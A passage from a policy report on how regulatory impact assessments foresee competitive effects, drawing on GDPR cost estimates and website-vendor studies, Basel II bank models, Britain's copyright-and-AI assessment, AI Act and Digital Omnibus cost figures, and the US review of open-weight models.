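Counts of who takes part in making AI rules need to start before any public consultation, because comment records would miss decisions made without one. For example, officials shelved sanctions on Chinese open-weight models after protests from Silicon Valley, before they had proposed a rule that anyone could comment on. Comment records would also miss the White House accord on superintelligence, whose parties were the president and six AI companies. Those companies will also develop the standards.

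The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which tells developers how they can meet their duties under the AI Act, is a better subject for a full study. Researchers could list who met the drafters before the first draft, record what each group asked for, and compare successive drafts. They could make similar counts for American consultations on AI where the government publishes the submissions. Software can find the changed passages, but people would have to judge whom each change helped.

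The coders couldn't use Wagner and colleagues' coding scheme, which counts a weaker rule as a gain for industry. A leading developer of closed models may welcome an expensive test that its open-weight rivals can't afford. Exempting small developers from the test would weaken the rule but help those with the least market power. The coders would need to separate leading developers, small developers, open-weight developers and users, and record who pays for each change as well as whether it makes the rule stricter.

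Income weights wouldn't capture most of these effects, because they apply to people, not companies. The founder of a struggling start-up may be rich, and if the start-up closes, its customers may pay higher prices years later. An analysis of an AI rule should therefore report costs to small developers separately, whatever weights it uses.

If the pattern in the EPA rules also holds for AI, funding small developers and public-interest groups to take part would improve balance more than asking officials to treat all comments equally. This funding would probably help most before the agency publishes its proposal, the stage at which public-interest groups were almost absent from the EPA's work.

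## Measured effects on markets: data protection and bank capital

A small firm can participate fully in writing a rule and still be harmed by it in ways nobody foresaw. To judge whether assessments foresee such harm, researchers need a forecast made before the rule and market data from after it. Both exist for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations collect and use personal data, and for the international bank capital rules that let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans.

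### One proposal, two assessments

The European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012 to replace a 1995 directive that the 27 member states had each put into law differently. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2012) estimated that the reform would save about €2.3 billion a year "purely in terms of administrative burden", meaning the cost of supplying information that the law requires. The Commission's press release, *Commission proposes a comprehensive reform of data protection rules* (2012), presented the figure as savings for businesses, which a reader could easily take for the net effect.

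In November the British government published its own assessment of the same draft. Hansard's *Data Protection* (2012) records a minister's statement that the proposal would cost the UK a net £100 million to £360 million a year. The Ministry of Justice's *Government response to Justice Select Committee's opinion* (2013) called the €2.3 billion figure a significant overestimate.

Most of the Commission's saving came from replacing many national laws with one. The full European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2012) built up this figure in five steps:

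1. The EU had about 21 million businesses outside finance.
2. Answers from a panel of 383 small firms suggested that the old directive imposed real costs on about 42% of them, or 8.8 million.
3. In surveys, 21% of retailers sold to consumers in other EU countries. The Commission applied that share to all 8.8 million.
4. It assumed that half of those firms also had an establishment abroad, such as a branch or an agent, which left 926,272.
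5. Adapting to each extra country's law cost a firm €2,500 for lawyers, €2,000 for translation and €500 for clerical work. Firms did this every five years, so the yearly cost was €1,000 per country.

The table multiplies these out. Counting two extra countries for the middle group and four for the last reproduces the Commission's total exactly.

| Firms active in | Number of firms | Extra countries counted | Yearly cost |
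|---|---|---|---|
| One other country | 88,217 | 1 | €88 million |
| Two or three others | 264,649 | 2 | €529 million |
| Four or more others | 573,407 | 4 | €2,294 million |
| Total | 926,273 | | €2,911 million |

The ministry disputed the number of firms. It pointed out that the EU had only 42,000 large businesses, and that smaller ones were less likely to face these costs (quoted in Information Age's *New EU data rules will cost UK £220m a year, says MoJ*). If only those 42,000 firms were affected, and each was active in four other countries, the cost of differing national laws would be €168 million a year, about 6% of the Commission's figure.

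The Commission's own documents partly support the ministry. One of the surveys behind the 21% covered only companies with more than ten employees, and the Commission applied the result to smaller ones, which make up over 90% of EU businesses. Only 5% of its small-firm panel reported difficulty in sending data to another member state, though more than half said they didn't know or that the question didn't apply to them. But 24% of the panel handled data about people in other member states, so counting only large businesses would give too low a figure.

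The two governments also differed over the costs of the new duties. One duty was to appoint a data protection officer, an employee or contractor who checks that an organisation follows the law.

| Yearly cost | Commission, for the whole EU | Ministry of Justice, for the UK alone |
|---|---|---|
| Officers or outside advice for small firms | €9.8 million (9,800 firms) | £30–180 million (42,000 firms) |
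| Reporting data breaches | €20 million (1,000 extra reports) | £30–130 million |
| More requests from people to see their own data | not counted | £12–37 million |

The Commission assumed that each affected small firm would buy four hours of outside advice a year, while the ministry assumed that each firm would have to pay an officer. They also counted very different numbers of firms. The Commission's text says that 0.001% of small firms handling personal data would need the advice, which would be 98 firms in the whole EU, but its table uses 0.1%.

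The assumption about large firms mattered even more. A data protection officer costs about €80,000 a year, so if all 40,000 large EU firms had to hire one, the bill would be €3.2 billion, more than the €2.3 billion saving. The Commission thought most already had someone doing the job. If 90% did, the bill would fall to €320 million. A survey of 506 British businesses supported the Commission's view, finding that the vast majority of those with more than 250 staff already employed such a person, according to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Report highlights uncertainty on cost of EU data protection reform*. The headline saving left out even the €320 million, because it covered only administrative costs. The annex that calculates those costs arrives at a net saving of €1.56 billion, not €2.3 billion.

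The same survey cast doubt on both governments' figures. It found that 87% of the businesses couldn't say what the reform would cost them, and 82% couldn't say what they already spent on data protection. The averages depended on estimates from a few large organisations.

The assessments at least showed where better evidence would have helped. A survey of how many small firms had paid for legal advice in a second country could have narrowed the largest gap, but it would have done less to bring the people who produced the figures into agreement. The Ministry of Justice's *Call for Evidence on the European Commission's data protection proposals* (2012) drew 143 responses, in which rights groups and members of the public generally welcomed stronger rights and businesses worried about burdens. British ministers said growth had to be the priority and used their assessment to argue for a looser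 law. The Commission's headline figure included no monetary value for privacy, the main benefit supporters hoped to gain.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on Reform of Personal Data Protection in the EU* (2011) also predicted that the reform would lower barriers to entry and improve competition within the EU. This forecast appeared in an annex on competitiveness, which the Commission added after its internal review board asked in September 2011 for a competition forecast and for clearer and more robust cost estimates. The Commission also revised its calculations. Later studies can test the forecast, although legislators changed the draft before adopting it in 2016. For instance, they dropped the rule that every company with more than 250 employees needed a data protection officer.

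### Websites and their suppliers

Most websites use outside vendors for tasks such as selling advertising space, counting visitors and hosting videos. Many of these vendors receive visitors' personal data, so each one adds to the site's legal risk under the GDPR, which allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which vendors the sites contacted.

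A week after enforcement began, the number of ties between websites and vendors had fallen by 15%. About three-quarters of the fall happened within two days of the deadline. Sites were much more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the vendors' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Four vendors with 25% each give 4 × 25², or 2,500. If one grows to 40% and the others shrink to 20% each, the index rises to 2,800.

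| | Before the GDPR | One week after | Change after one week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index, all vendors | 146 | 171 | +17% | +0.6% |
| Index, advertising vendors | 348 | 436 | +25% | +6.3% |
| Average vendors per site | 14.5 | 12.5 | −14% | +0.3% |

Google's share of all the ties rose from 28.8% to 31.9% in the first week, while concentration among vendors other than Google and Facebook fell by 6%. Google and Facebook gained a larger share of a smaller market, but both still lost business in absolute terms. The share of sites using Google Analytics, for example, dropped from 78% to 72%.

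By the end of 2018 most of the change had disappeared. Johnson and colleagues are cautious about the later months, because the number of vendors per site had been growing for years and they had no clean control group of unaffected websites. Regulators also issued no fines to this industry until the end of 2020, so sites may have learned that bringing vendors back was safe. Advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, stayed more concentrated. The study measured market shares, not prices, so it doesn't show that the large vendors used their position to charge more.

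*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert et al., 2022) found a similar result across more than 110,000 websites. All the vendors lost ties to websites, but Google lost proportionally less and so gained market share, notably in advertising and analytics. The data were collected as if by a user in the United States, whom the GDPR doesn't protect, so the study measured how far websites changed their behaviour for everyone. The two studies used very different samples, so their agreement is unlikely to be due to chance.

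The details would have been hard to forecast. Economists had warned before 2018 that asking for consent would favour large firms, because people agree more readily to companies they know. Concentration did rise, but by about the same amount on sites with consent tools (20%) as on sites without them (17%), and few sites showed visitors a list of vendors. Large firms gained because of how websites chose their vendors, a step the warning had left out. Sites with few European visitors also cut about twice as many vendors as sites whose visitors were mostly European. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors risks as much as any other for much less gain.

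### Small websites, small companies and mobile apps

The effects on websites lasted longer. Miller, Skiera and Schmitt (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation*, studied 6,387 websites and compared traffic that the GDPR covered with visits by non-European users to non-European sites. The average site had lost 5% of its weekly visits after three months and 10% after 18 months. The smallest tenth of sites lost 21.5% and the largest tenth 9.0%. Miller and colleagues think the most likely reasons are that sites could no longer use personal data as freely to attract new visitors, and that people became more aware of privacy. But nearly a quarter of sites gained visits, so some of the traffic probably moved between sites.

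Evidence on profits also suggests that small companies suffered more, but the size of the effect is uncertain. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, a 2022 working paper by Chen, Frey and Presidente, compared companies with more and less business in the EU. Profits fell by 8% on average among the exposed companies, and by almost twice as much among small technology companies. There was no significant effect on the largest technology companies. The version that Frey and Presidente published in 2024 reports a much smaller effect. According to *GDPR* (2025), a paper from the French data protection regulator CNIL, it found that technology firms' profits fell by only 2.1% and their sales did not fall. Because the estimate shrank so much between versions, an assessor should rely on its direction more than its size.

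In *Before and after GDPR*, Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021) examined the code of nearly two million Android apps collected from the British app store before and after the law took effect. Third-party tracking was about as common as before, and a few large companies still controlled most of it. The study can't show whether tracking would have grown without the GDPR.

These findings are less contradictory than they seem. The website data show a sharp change in the first weeks that had mostly faded by December, and a comparison of apps years apart would miss it. App developers also have less freedom than websites to be selective, because tracking companies supply ready-made software whose code the developers usually can't see. Kollnig and colleagues' results still cast doubt on any claim that the GDPR made digital markets in general more concentrated. The results are equally discouraging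 for supporters who had hoped the law would reduce tracking.

CNIL raises several objections to this whole body of research:

- **Control groups.** Many companies outside Europe follow the GDPR anyway, so a comparison with them may understate its effects.
- **Other causes.** Researchers can mistake a change that Google made to its own app store for an effect of the law.
- **Choice of industry.** Most studies cover online advertising, which depends on personal data far more than manufacturing or ordinary services do.
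- **Missing benefits.** Few researchers have measured what people gain from better privacy, or what companies gain from better security.

The last objection could change the overall conclusion. CNIL cites an estimate that more control over their data would be worth £1.1 billion a year to British consumers. A third of that would roughly cancel the upper end of the ministry's £100–360 million net cost. The two figures come from different years and concern different policies, so the comparison only shows how much the result depends on a benefit that is rarely measured.

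CNIL enforces the GDPR in France and has an interest in the regulation's reputation, but it accepts that large companies find compliance easier. Its argument that high compliance costs and weak enforcement cannot coexist in one country is weaker. Companies can spend money on compliance because they fear a fine that never comes, as websites did in May 2018.

In the market with the best data, the Commission's forecast about competition was therefore wrong in the short run. In its annex, the Commission had considered companies with branches in several countries, which would have fewer laws to follow, but not which suppliers those companies would stop buying from.

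### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank's capital is the money its owners would lose before its depositors and other lenders lost anything. Regulators set a minimum so that banks can survive bad years. Under the standard international rules, a bank multiplies each loan by a fixed risk weight and must hold capital equal to 8% of the result. A loan to a company without a credit rating has a weight of 100%, so the bank must hold €8 million of capital against a €100 million loan.

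Fixed risk weights give banks a reason to lend to riskier companies, which pay more interest even though the loans require the same capital as loans to safe ones. The Basel Committee, in which the world's main bank supervisors agree on common standards, tried to correct this in 2004 with rules known as Basel II. Once supervisors had approved its model, a bank could estimate each borrower's probability of default and use it in a formula that set the risk weight. Building a model required specialists and years of data on past defaults, so it was worthwhile mainly for large banks.

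The table applies the Basel II formula to a hypothetical bank. The bank loses 45% of a loan when the borrower defaults, and its loans have an average of 2.5 years left.

| | Fixed weight | Model, 1% yearly default | Model, 0.5% yearly default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk weight | 100% | 92% | 70% |
| Capital for a €100 million loan | €8.0 million | €7.4 million | €5.6 million |
| Loans that €80 million of capital can support | €1.00 billion | €1.08 billion | €1.44 billion |

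Suppose the true default rate is 1% but the large bank's model predicts 0.5%. That low estimate lets it lend €1.44 billion, while a small competitor with the same capital and the same borrowers can lend €1 billion. If 10% of borrowers default in a recession, the large bank loses about €65 million of its €80 million of capital, and the small one loses €45 million.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) tested whether banks behaved this way, using records of individual loans in Germany. German banks had moved to the model-based approach in stages from 2007, so for a time some loans came under models and others under fixed weights. An earlier version of the study reports that the models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual ones. Loans made under the model-based approach had lower risk weights than the others, yet they defaulted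 more often and caused larger losses.

Bad luck could explain part of the underestimate, because the financial crisis arrived soon after the new rules, and any model built on data from good years would have underestimated risk. But the banks charged higher interest on the loans they made under the models, which suggests their lending staff knew about the risk that the official estimates left out. The banks that stood to gain most from low estimates also understated risk the most, a pattern that honest mistakes would not obviously produce.

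As a result, large banks' capital requirements fell, and they expanded their lending and gained market share at the expense of smaller banks that had stayed with fixed weights. The Basel Committee intended some advantage, because it wanted to reward banks for adopting better methods of measuring risk, but it did not intend the extra advantage from understating risk. The study covers one country and an unusual period, so the size of the error may differ elsewhere, but the incentive to understate risk is the same wherever a bank's own estimate sets its capital requirement.

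Supervisors eventually limited the gain instead of abolishing the models. In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an output floor, which stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. The EU's phase-in began in 2025. If the bank in the example had only loans of this kind, the floor would require €5.8 million of capital for every €100 million lent. That is only slightly more than the €5.6 million it would otherwise need if it reported 0.5% when the truth was 1%, but well above the €4.0 million it would need if it reported 0.25%.

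A floor also applies to true and false estimates alike. A bank whose borrowers really do default at a rate of 0.25% has to hold the same €5.8 million, so it has less reason to look for such safe borrowers. Supervisors accepted this loss of precision because checking every model had proved too difficult. In setting the floor at 72.5%, they chose how much precision to give up for how much protection, and they could not have settled that with any amount of data on defaults.

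### What a competition checklist would have caught

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes a checklist to help officials notice when a proposed rule might harm competition. It asks whether the rule could:

- **limit the number or range of suppliers**, for example through a licence or a higher cost of entry;
- **limit suppliers' ability to compete**, for example by restricting advertising or by raising costs for some suppliers relative to others;
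- **reduce their incentive to compete**, for example by letting an industry regulate itself or by exempting it from competition law;
- **limit customers' choices and information**, for example by making it harder to switch supplier.

A single "yes" warrants a fuller study, which should look for a less harmful way to reach the same goal. The checklist doesn't require a monetary forecast, so an official can use it before the main choices are fixed.

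For bank capital, the answer to the question about relative costs would clearly have been "yes", because Basel II made lending cheaper for banks that could afford a model and did not lower costs for the others. A fuller study could have considered a floor from the beginning, or a simple model that small banks could share. Officials probably knew about this advantage without a checklist, since rewarding better risk measurement was part of the plan. The checklist's main use would have been to make them state publicly who would pay for the reward.

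The checklist would not have revealed that banks would understate their risks. That is a problem of honesty and incentives, and none of the four questions covers who supplies the numbers a rule depends on. Researchers could detect the understatement only because borrowers default every year, which gave them thousands of outcomes to compare with the predictions. Frontier AI developers also assess their own models, but nobody has a comparable record for the rarest and worst harms.

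The answer for the GDPR would also have been "yes", because officers, audits and legal advice cost a small firm more in proportion to its size. But the Commission had already gone beyond a checklist by studying competitiveness, at its review board's request, and exempting most small firms from the most expensive duties. It still predicted more competition. The vendors that lost most in May 2018 did so because their customers thought them risky or easy to do without, and an exemption from paperwork does little to change that. To foresee these losses, an official would have had to trace the rule's effects from the websites to their suppliers. The checklist includes a question about whether a standard gives some suppliers an advantage over others, which might have led a careful reader to do this, but nothing in it requires such an analysis.

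Measuring market shares before and after a rule is more reliable than expecting officials to anticipate every such step. The European Commission planned to first evaluate the data protection law three years after the law took effect, and in 2012 it listed what it would monitor. The list included companies' compliance costs, national regulators' resources, the number of complaints and people's confidence in going online. It didn't include the market shares of companies that handle personal data, although the annex on competitiveness had made a forecast about competition. Johnson and colleagues could measure the change in concentration only because they had begun recording websites' vendors before the deadline.

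## Government assessments written for AI rules

Assessments of AI rules are too recent for anyone to compare their forecasts with market data, but researchers can already see what happened to each dispute afterwards. The clearest test is a British assessment of copyright and AI, because Parliament ordered it as a way to end a deadlock.

### Copyright and AI in Britain

AI developers train models on enormous quantities of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. Developers want to use whatever they can lawfully reach, while writers, artists and publishers want them to ask first and pay. In December 2024 the British government asked for views on four policies for text and data mining, which means using software to copy and analyse large collections of works and includes training a model:

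- **No change:** training in the UK on copyright works usually requires permission.
- **Compulsory licences:** developers would need licences even for models trained abroad, if they offered them in the UK, and would have to disclose what they trained on.
- **Broad exception:** developers could train on any work they could lawfully reach, and its owner could not refuse.
- **Opt-out exception:** developers could do the same unless the owner had reserved the rights, and would have to disclose some information about their training data.

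The government preferred the opt-out exception. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* reports that the government received 11,520 responses, most of them reflecting the views of the creative industries. According to News Anyway's *Cambridge report finds UK creatives want AI firms forced to disclose training* (2026), 88% of the 10,112 people and organisations that used the online survey backed compulsory licences and 3% backed the opt-out exception. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures show how well the creative industries had mobilised, not public opinion.

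Meanwhile, the argument had spread to a data bill going through Parliament. Berry and Huang, of the law firm Linklaters, describe the compromise, which required the government to publish an economic assessment of each of the four policies and a separate report on the use of copyright works in AI.

Both documents appeared on 18 March 2026. The assessment, the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), does not put a monetary value on the policies' costs and benefits or name a preferred option, on the grounds that the evidence and other countries' laws are changing too fast. The table summarises its conclusions.

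| | Rights holders | AI developers in the UK | Users of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Licensing grows, but the largest deals may go only to large owners | Little prospect of training frontier models; legal risk for small firms | Adoption continues, perhaps more slowly than it could |
| Compulsory licences | Potentially the most income, unless developers leave | Highest costs, hardest on small firms | More trust, but perhaps fewer models and higher prices |
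| Broad exception | Probably some lost income and less reason to create | Largest gain | Uncertain; specialised models may get cheaper |
| Opt-out exception | Could gain or lose; opting out costs money | Smaller gain than from a broad exception | Foreign models stay available |

Almost every entry in the assessment depends on what other countries do. Developers mostly train their largest models abroad, often in the United States, where they argue that the law lets them use copyright works without a licence. If American courts agree, a broad exception in Britain would change little, because developers could already train without a licence in the United States. If American courts rule for rights holders, the same exception would be worth much more to developers in Britain and cost British rights holders much more. The assessment therefore uses two baselines, one with little licensing and one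 with a growing licensing market. This is more honest than choosing one, but the answer to the main question still depends on foreign courts.

The two sides also rejected the opt-out exception for opposite reasons. Many rights holders expected opting out to be so difficult that most works would remain available to developers, while many developers expected owners to opt out so many works that too little would remain. They can't both be right, and the EU has a similar exception, so researchers could count how many works owners have reserved there and how often developers comply. The government plans to monitor this. The results could remove one side's objection, but not that of artists who think nobody should use their work without asking.

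Surveys were less helpful. In one, 99% of creators said that developers had taken their work without consent. In another, 22% of artists had identified their work in training data and 63% were unsure. In a survey for a technology trade association, 83% of respondents expected disclosure rules to delay AI services in the UK. The government noted that the association's members largely favour an exception.

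#### Large and small firms

The assessment is more useful on competition, because it separates large firms from small ones in both the creative and AI industries. About 93% of creative firms and 70% of AI companies have fewer than ten employees, yet most reported licensing deals are between large rights holders and large developers. Four American AI companies made all of the roughly 14 main deals with British-owned content companies in 2024.

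Compulsory licences would favour large developers, which can pay for licences and lawyers that start-ups can't, and large publishers, which can bargain better than freelance illustrators. If leading developers withdrew their models from Britain, small companies that build products on those models would also suffer. The opt-out exception would favour large firms too, because small creators would find it harder to label their works and check that developers obeyed, while multinational developers already follow comparable rules in the EU. The broad exception would help small developers most, since they can't easily move their training abroad, but small creators would struggle to afford the tools that block unwanted copying.

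The government's decision to wait for better evidence was reasonable, but keeping the law as it is also favours large developers and rights holders over smaller ones. Large developers can train in other countries, and large rights holders can sue or make deals.

#### What a threshold could have shown

The assessment does contain large sums, which are easy to misread. The creative industries produce £146 billion a year, but £62 billion of that comes from software and computer services, a category that includes AI developers. Adopting AI throughout the economy could add £55–140 billion to national output in 2030, but that range doesn't measure the effect of any copyright policy.

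The government could have used these sums to calculate a threshold. If compulsory licences brought British rights holders an extra £200 million a year (an invented figure), losing between 0.14% and 0.36% of the gains from AI adoption would cancel that out. The choice would then depend heavily on whether leading developers would leave and how easily their customers could switch to another model. The evidence is thin and mixed. Meta cancelled the European release of one model in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation, but the assessment found no such withdrawals in response to the EU's disclosure rules. In a British survey, only about 1% of businesses said that copyright risks were preventing or delaying their use of AI.

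Such a threshold would put no value on consent, but it would at least have told both sides which fact to argue about.

#### The dispute afterwards

When the UK government published the assessment, it announced that it no longer preferred the opt-out exception. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the creative industries had strongly opposed both exceptions, and that AI developers feared that either no change or compulsory licences would make Britain less competitive. The government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that most respondents had rejected its original preference. That opposition explains the change at least as well as the economic analysis, which found the opt-out exception's effects on creators uncertain, not clearly bad.

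Each side can find support in the assessment. Rights holders can cite its conclusion that compulsory licences could help the creative industries grow, and developers can cite its conclusion that existing law effectively prevents the training of foundation models in Britain. Neither side has changed its main demand. In December, News Anyway reported that technology companies were still lobbying for an exception and that the creative industries wanted the government to rule one out. The creative industries also want a legal duty to disclose training data, while many technology companies prefer voluntary or light rules. In August the government had offered a review of best practice on disclosure, according to its reply to Phelan in the parliamentary petition *Protect creators' rights*.

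The follow-up work has also been slow. On 13 October the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote to a minister asking who was now responsible for the policy and when the review would appear (House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026)). Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, had not set out a clear policy by late October, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit* (2026). The law firm expects the Court of Appeal to rule in 2027 on whether importing a model trained abroad can infringe British copyright. If the court rules that it can, rights holders will gain much of what they want from compulsory licences without a new law.

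The assessment did help to end the deadlock over the data bill, because both sides rejected each other's policy but could accept a promise of analysis. But neither side seems to have changed which outcomes it would accept.

### The AI Act and its cost estimates

The EU's assessment of the AI Act, unlike the British one, did choose a policy. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) compares five:

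1. a voluntary label for trustworthy AI;
2. separate rules for each sector;
3. compulsory requirements for high-risk uses;
4. the same requirements, plus voluntary codes of conduct for other uses;
5. compulsory requirements for all uses.

The Commission chose compulsory requirements for high-risk AI, combined with voluntary codes. It estimated that compliance would cost €100–500 million in total by 2025, equal to up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, and that checking compliance could add another 2–5%. It described benefits such as safer products and better protection of rights but did not quantify them. Industry and public authorities supported limiting compulsory rules to high-risk uses, while citizens and campaign groups were more likely to disagree.

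The total depended on how many AI systems would count as high-risk. The Commission estimated that 5% to 15% would, a threefold difference that could account for most of the fivefold range in cost. Critics also disputed the cost for each company. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, objected that the Commission had assumed a wage of €32 an hour, although AI specialists earn much more. He also wrote that the Commission's internal review board had at first rejected the assessment because of the high compliance costs it predicted.

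A larger disagreement was over whether to count the cost of a quality management system, a set of documented procedures that the law requires from providers of high-risk AI. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left it out because they believed most AI companies already had such a system and that including the cost would be misleading. The Center for Data Innovation, an industry-friendly think tank, included it and warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000. CEPS (2021), the research institute whose cost study the think tank had used, replied that only a company starting from nothing would pay the full amount.

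The table combines the institute's figures with the costs per application that accompany *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's opinion on the draft.

| Cost in the first year, one high-risk system | Company with a quality system | Company without one |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | €6,000–7,000 | €6,000–7,000 |
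| Checking compliance | €3,000–7,500 | €3,000–7,500 |
| Setting up a quality system | 0 | €193,000–330,000 |
| Maintaining it | no extra cost | €71,400 |
| Total | €9,000–14,500 | €273,400–415,900 |

Doubling the hourly wage would add at most a few thousand euros to the cost of the requirements, whereas a company without a quality system would face a total about 30 times higher. If even one company in ten had to build such a system, the average cost would rise by €26,000–40,000, more than all the other costs combined. The Commission could reasonably leave this cost out only if nearly every affected company already had a system, and new, small companies were the most likely to lack one.

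The executive summary acknowledges that small companies would bear similar costs to large ones, but argues that they would benefit more from public trust in AI because large companies can rely on their brands. That is plausible, but after the GDPR came into force, websites dropped small suppliers much more often than large ones, so a law meant to increase trust can still lead customers to choose well-known companies.

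The five options in the Commission's 2021 assessment didn't treat general-purpose models as a separate category. Legislators added duties for those models in later negotiations, after ChatGPT had made them a political issue. The assessment therefore doesn't estimate what it costs to evaluate a frontier model, how evaluation affects open-weight developers, or how much harm it prevents. The duties are now the Act's most important provisions for frontier AI, and they became law without the comparison of options that the Commission had made for hiring software. The Commission plans to evaluate the whole Act in 2029.

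### Amending the AI Act without an impact assessment

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the AI Act and delay its rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. Under the proposal, some of these rules could start as late as December 2027 and others as late as August 2028, unless the necessary technical standards were ready sooner.

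The Commission wrote no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes "technical in nature". *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, points out that the Commission's own guidance requires an assessment whenever there is a choice between policy options. The Commission clearly had such a choice, since telecoms companies wanted the rules to start a year after the standards were in place, another industry group wanted fixed dates, and campaign groups disputed the need for any delay. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* argues that the changes were substantive, not technical, and that the Commission had not properly assessed their effects.

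The proposal did come with some analysis. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published on the same day, estimates the effects of this proposal and of a companion one on data and cybersecurity, and has annexes on competitiveness and small firms. Niestadt reports these savings for the AI proposal:

| Change | Yearly saving for businesses |
|---|---|
| Ending companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | €222.75 million |
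| Delaying the high-risk rules | €68–204 million |
| Extending small-firm relief to somewhat larger firms | €2.5 million |
| Headline total | up to €429.5 million |

The Commission's headline savings figure uses the top of the range for the delay. Using the bottom, the total is about €293 million. More than half of the headline figure comes from ending the duty on staff knowledge, but the final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still requires companies to take measures to support that knowledge, so the savings are likely to be smaller than the Commission expected.

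The cybersecurity chapter's estimate of what businesses would save from a single portal for reporting incidents depends heavily on how many incidents they report. They would save €294,800 a year if they kept reporting as few as they did in 2024, or €41.5 million if they reported every one. The chapter also reuses the 2012 estimate that about 927,000 businesses process personal data in more than one EU country, rounding it up to a million. The British government disputed essentially the same number when the EU was preparing the GDPR.

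In the final text, agreed in May 2026, legislators explain that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". The 2021 assessment had counted on standards to keep costs down, so those arguing about wages and quality systems had missed an important source of cost. Separate cost forecasts for standards arriving on time and arriving late would have been more useful to companies.

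Legislators also banned systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, a ban that the Commission's main proposals did not include. It covers systems intended for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. For the second group, it makes some allowance for how the developer released the model, including as open source. As with general-purpose models, the Commission had finished its analysis before legislators added a rule that matters to open-weight developers.

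Industry groups had generally welcomed the proposal, but *The AI Omnibus* (2026), from the campaign network EDRi, concluded that the law weakens the AI Act and encourages more lobbying. The savings estimate couldn't have persuaded EDRi, because it was objecting to lost protection, and Niestadt's briefing gives no figure for that loss.

#### The Ombudsman's ruling

On 23 June 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, closed three cases about laws on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farming that the Commission had proposed without impact assessments. Her *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) finds that the Commission's procedural failures amounted to maladministration. The Commission had justified skipping the assessments by calling the proposals urgent. The cases didn't cover the AI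 omnibus, for which it gave a different reason.

The Ombudsman objected that the Commission had never defined urgency, so its leaders could call anything urgent. They gave other departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability proposal. The Commission has since agreed to record and publish its reasons for skipping an assessment. But its new criteria for urgency include a "political context creating a need for urgent action", which would exempt almost any law that politicians want quickly from assessment.

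It also promised to publish its supporting analysis within three months of a proposal. The analysis for the AI omnibus came out sooner than that, but three months is a long time when legislators can agree on a law in less than six, as they did in this case. "Technical" needs a definition as much as "urgent" does. A workable definition of "technical" would exclude any change that reduces a group's protection and that the group opposes for that reason, since such a change involves a trade-off.

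### The American decision on open weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. President Biden had ordered this study of whether the government should restrict powerful open-weight models. The agency compared restricting them, monitoring them and promoting them, and recommended monitoring. It did not estimate an overall monetary value for any of the three options.

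The NTIA assessed the marginal risk of open-weight models by comparing them with closed models and other existing technology. It compared benefits in the same way, though many risk assessments leave them out. It concluded that open weights could help small companies and researchers, although these groups would still need expensive computing power to compete with the leading developers. Its main analysis therefore considered competition and access alongside safety.

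The method drew partly on *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), in which Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out six steps for assessing a possible misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of how much open models add to the risk.
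5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies skipped some of these steps. A study might show, for example, that a model can explain how to make a pathogen, without checking whether a library or search engine would explain it just as well. They thought the marginal risk of open models was low for finding software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier to produce and defences were weak.

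The framework's conclusions go out of date quickly, though its questions may not. Its judgement about software flaws was made in early 2024, long before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Its judgement about sexual images has aged better, since the EU has now banned systems that produce them. An assessment of this kind needs an expiry date, after which officials repeat the steps.

The NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence about new models, compare it with indicators of danger, and act if the evidence justified restrictions. But it left the government to develop the indicators and the thresholds for acting. Without them, two officials could read the same test results and still disagree about whether to act. Since nobody can recall open weights once they are released, officials would also do better to test the leading closed models before open ones catch up.

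American policy then changed several times, with little reference to the thresholds the NTIA had asked for. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open ones. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order the same month, and his administration withdrew the export rule in May. In July its AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models, mainly to promote innovation and American influence abroad. A year later, officials were discussing sanctions on Chinese open-weight models.

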